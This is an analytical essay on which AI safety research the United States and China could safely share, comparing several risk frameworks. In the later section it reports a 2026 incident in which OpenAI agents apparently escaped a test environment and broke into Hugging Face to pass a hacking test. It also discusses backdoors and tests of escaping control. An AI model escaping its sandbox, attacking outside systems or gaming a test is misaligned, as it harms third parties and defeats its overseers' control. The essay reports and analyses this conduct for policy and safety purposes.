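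The Cognitive Revolution's host asked Chinese researchers several times whether anyone was trying to base an AI system's values on Confucian ideas, and found nobody who was. One professor said that his generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, and added, "We're all engineers." That is one man's opinion, but Confucian ideas are unlikely to explain much about how engineers who have never studied them run experiments.

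In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies openly attacked NeurIPS, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese scientists avoid open conflict. But the societies had official support and were criticising foreigners, which is much easier than criticising one's own dean.

Observing researchers as they work together would give better evidence of whether culture hinders collaboration than asking them about one another's manners. The Tsinghua hub plans to bring foreign researchers to Beijing for extended stays and to pay for its own students to visit centres abroad. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommended such exchanges in 2020, when they knew of none devoted to AI research. If visitors and hosts can read each other's papers and nobody blocks their projects, but they still fail to finish them, culture will be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

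## Which safety research rivals could share

Even researchers who get on well can have good reasons not to work together. A technique that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, because the model does fewer things that nobody asked for, but it also makes the model a better product or a better weapon. This has already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest and Williams (2024) warn that sharing such techniques with a rival would also help it build more useful systems, including offensive ones.

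Joint work can also reveal secrets. Researchers need to know a country's digital infrastructure well to estimate how much damage hackers with AI could do to it, and few governments would show that infrastructure to a rival. A partner could also put a backdoor, a hidden flaw to exploit later, into software the teams build together.

Sharing could make a catastrophe more likely. If it helps a rival catch up, both sides may cut corners on safety to get ahead. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of such races. In the older model, knowing more about each other's progress increases the danger, but in the newer one it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

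Some critics also distrust Beijing's motives. Force Distance Times (2024) predicted that Beijing would trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data. At the Geneva talks that May, the Chinese side did press for an end to export controls.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety standards. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state may fear that a rival would use shared AI research to attack it, a concern that doesn't arise when Boeing shares safety data with Airbus. Whether such distrust is reasonable depends on what the two sides would share.

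### A test with four risks

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against four risks of collaboration. Joint work could make the world's best AI systems more capable, including at harmful tasks. It could help a rival catch up with the leader, either through the results or through access to knowledge and equipment. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. It could also give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

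| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

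Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about what a developer must do when a model becomes dangerous. They score best because drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues accuse some Chinese organisations of this, though they call it the exception.

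Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Asking what data went into a model may reveal something valuable to the inspector. If the developer names a dataset and the inspector only confirms that the developer trained the model on it, the inspector learns little else. The two sides can therefore agree beforehand on what each will learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly over each other's territory and take pictures, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

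Verification is riskier than drafting protocols because inspectors in a data centre may learn how its security works. A partner could also hide a flaw in the checking method and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. Proving compliance while revealing very little is still hard, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls it a central research challenge.

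Evaluations measure what a model can do, so they rarely improve it directly. However, testers use techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use them too. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the phrase into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon also contains specialist knowledge, and anyone who wants such a model can use the test to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

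Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A computing cluster built for joint safety experiments could also train a model for hacking, and either partner could tamper with it. Some infrastructure is fairly harmless, such as Inspect, the testing software that the British institute publishes and a Chinese laboratory can already download.

The differences between the areas are modest. Bucknall and colleagues scored evaluations half a step worse than verification on three of the four risks and the same on the fourth, based on judgement rather than measurement. They say these scores are no reason to avoid joint work on evaluations or infrastructure. The choice of project within an area probably matters more than the area itself, since a shared test for racial bias is much safer than a shared test for bioweapons.

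Bucknall and colleagues assess only the four risks and deliberately leave the specific benefits of each area for later work. A protocol could therefore pass their test easily and still achieve nothing. Cooperating on verification has a clearer benefit, because a checking method that one country develops alone is of little use if the other suspects it is rigged.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

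The best precedent for joint work on verification is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but argued for years about how to measure an explosion. The experiment developed and tested seismic monitoring for the treaty, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The treaty came into force in 1990.

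The scientists needed to know how big the explosion was but not how the bomb worked. An AI equivalent would let Chinese inspectors confirm that an American company had stayed within an agreed limit on computing power, without seeing its model or training methods.

The comparison is imperfect because the Americans and Soviets already had a treaty, so they knew what they were trying to check. The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI training. A nuclear explosion also shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

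The United States and the Soviet Union also had long experience of dealing with each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that this helped them share the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Similar cooperation with China and Pakistan ran into trouble because they had had too little earlier contact with the United States, even though other conditions tended to favour sharing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a related finding by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that sharing complex safety technologies requires more trust, because explaining them exposes more secrets. The United States and China might therefore do better to begin with a simple project, even if it isn't the most useful one.

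### Two other lists

Guest and Williams wrote their list for unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. They wanted to avoid two kinds of leak. The first, which they call proliferation, is spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI. The second, unintended capabilities disclosure, is revealing how advanced a country's AI is when its government would rather keep that quiet.

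Guest and Williams's second concern is that discussing safety work can reveal what a company's models can do. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing whether its models can help make bioweapons, the others may conclude that the newest one can. A sudden increase in safety measures could reveal just as much. Guest and Williams therefore favour subjects that experts can discuss using public information, such as regulation, good practice for developers, red lines and published research on how AI could cause a catastrophe.

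They also name three technical fields that are unlikely to make AI much more useful: how AI systems behave when they interact, how to stop them from seeking power, and how to notice when one is acting strangely. The first suits joint work because a Chinese trading program and an American one could together cause a crash that neither developer would have seen in its own tests.

Governments may want to disclose the same information that Guest and Williams tell experts to withhold. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rivals tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, partly to prepare for inspections. The two proposals are compatible, since Guest and Williams object only to disclosures that a government hasn't approved. Scientists at informal meetings can't give that approval on their government's behalf.

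Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which American and Chinese documents already agreed, rather than subjects that were safe to share. They found the strongest agreement on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, using AI itself to improve safety, and consulting a wide range of people. Both countries also wanted to test models, but American documents focused more on weapons and cyberattacks, and Chinese ones more on forbidden content.

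| Subject | Bucknall and colleagues | Guest and Williams | Siddiqui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice and standards | Minimal risk | Lower risk if nobody reveals technical secrets | Recommend talks on the safety of commercial products |
| Red lines and danger thresholds | Suitable for a shared protocol | Lower risk | Think early agreement is possible |
| Testing models | Safer for bias than for weapons | Share tests for escaping control, not for attacks | Both countries want tests but stress different dangers |
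| Protecting models from theft | Share standards, not actual defences | Details could help thieves | Both countries are concerned |
| Labelling AI-generated content | One use of verification | Not listed | Recommend industry talks that include Chinese companies |

All three lists support work on common standards and on thresholds for dangerous abilities. They seem to conflict over tests related to national security, which Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss but the other two lists treat as sensitive. But the governments could require every developer to test whether its models help with bioweapons, and agree on the score that would stop a release, without exchanging the test questions.

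The three lists aren't independent, though. Saad Siddiqui led the document study and co-led the one with Bucknall. Guest and Williams thank him for his advice, and one of Bucknall's co-authors also works at IAPS.

### Trying the test on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find something that would help them pass. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai had helped to contain the incident. Xiao saw this as evidence that international cooperation is needed.

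Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to investigate an attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and worked out in hours rather than days what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun using open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams connected.

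However, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack, not with detecting or stopping it. The company's staff removed the intruder by closing the security flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The company mentions no help from Z.ai's employees or anyone else in China. It used a published Chinese product, which is not scientific collaboration. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

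The case weakens the argument for avoiding all Chinese AI. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the tools that had failed. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors. Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, is on the US Entity List, but the listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

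Now suppose that American, Chinese and British evaluators wanted to review the incident together. Applying the four risks gives roughly this result:

| Material | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A timeline and a common severity rating | Yes | Much of the timeline is public, and a rating scale is a protocol |
| General lessons about containing agents | Yes | Every developer needs them, and they needn't describe particular defences |
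| Ways to prove that the records are complete | Yes | This is verification, and it doesn't require handing over the records |
| Software flaws that the agents found | After repair | Earlier disclosure would help attackers |
| Full records of the agents' actions | No | They contain hacking methods and show what an unreleased model can do |
| The unreleased model and its training data | No | They could help a rival catch up |

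A review on these terms would help the people running the new US-China incident channel agree on what counts as serious. But it would not explain why the agents did it, which is the most important scientific question. METR, the American organisation that tests AI models, wants investigators to find out whether training rewarded similar behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this would require running the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Hardly any of that could pass the test for a Chinese reviewer.

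Even American reviewers worked under restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from another American group spent six days at OpenAI. They saw more than a thousand unredacted records, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, and it removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

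Chinese and British evaluators could still contribute by writing some of the questions for reviewers who have access. They could also recreate the situation with an open-weight model in a sealed network and publish what made the model more or less likely to cheat. Open-weight models are already public, so the experiment would expose no company's secrets. However, a weaker model might not behave like OpenAI's, and the researchers would have to leave any hacking methods it discovered out of the published results.

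### Where the test falls short

The line between safety research and capability research shifts over time. The phrase "think step by step" looked harmless at first but later became part of commercial products. In 2024 Guest and Williams thought it safer to share tests of whether a model can escape human control than tests of whether it can attack, because they found it hard to imagine a rival using an escape against another country. But in July 2026 the same agents escaped from one company's test and attacked another company, using much the same skills for both. Tests for escaping control now look more sensitive. Any list of subjects that are safe to share needs regular review, preferably by people who know what the newest models can do.

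The lists also mainly reflect Western worries. None of the 22 people on Bucknall's team gave a Chinese affiliation, and their test fits the fears of a country that wants to keep its lead. A Chinese team might have added other risks, such as inspections used as cover for spying, or safety standards that only American companies can afford to meet.

Xiao considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology, although Bucknall and colleagues treat both subjects as sensitive. The two views are closer in practice, because two of her suggestions on cyberattacks are protocols: a list of infrastructure that nobody should attack and a voluntary list of unacceptable uses of AI. She thinks the effects of AI on children and jobs may be the least politically sensitive subjects, though they have little to do with keeping AI under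 control.

Politics can also prevent cooperation on a technically safe subject. Xiao calls the main obstacles "less technical than political", and in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* she warns that cooperation becomes difficult if each side treats every advance in AI as a loss for the other. American rules don't separate subjects by the four risks either. The renewed science agreement leaves out AI, and the National Science Foundation's original proposal would have barred its grantees from using their grants to write an incident form with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, just as it would have barred joint work on hacking. Conversely, the former US officials in Kimmel's poll were relatively hopeful about using AI to repair open source software, even though this requires close knowledge of security holes.

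Publication avoids some of these obstacles. A British team can publish a new method for detecting deception, and a laboratory in Shanghai can use it the next day without a joint grant, a visa or an agreement between governments. Hugging Face benefited from Z.ai's work in the same way. But criminals can read published research too, so this works only for research that would be safe in anyone's hands. For more sensitive work, the partners still have to decide how far to trust each other.
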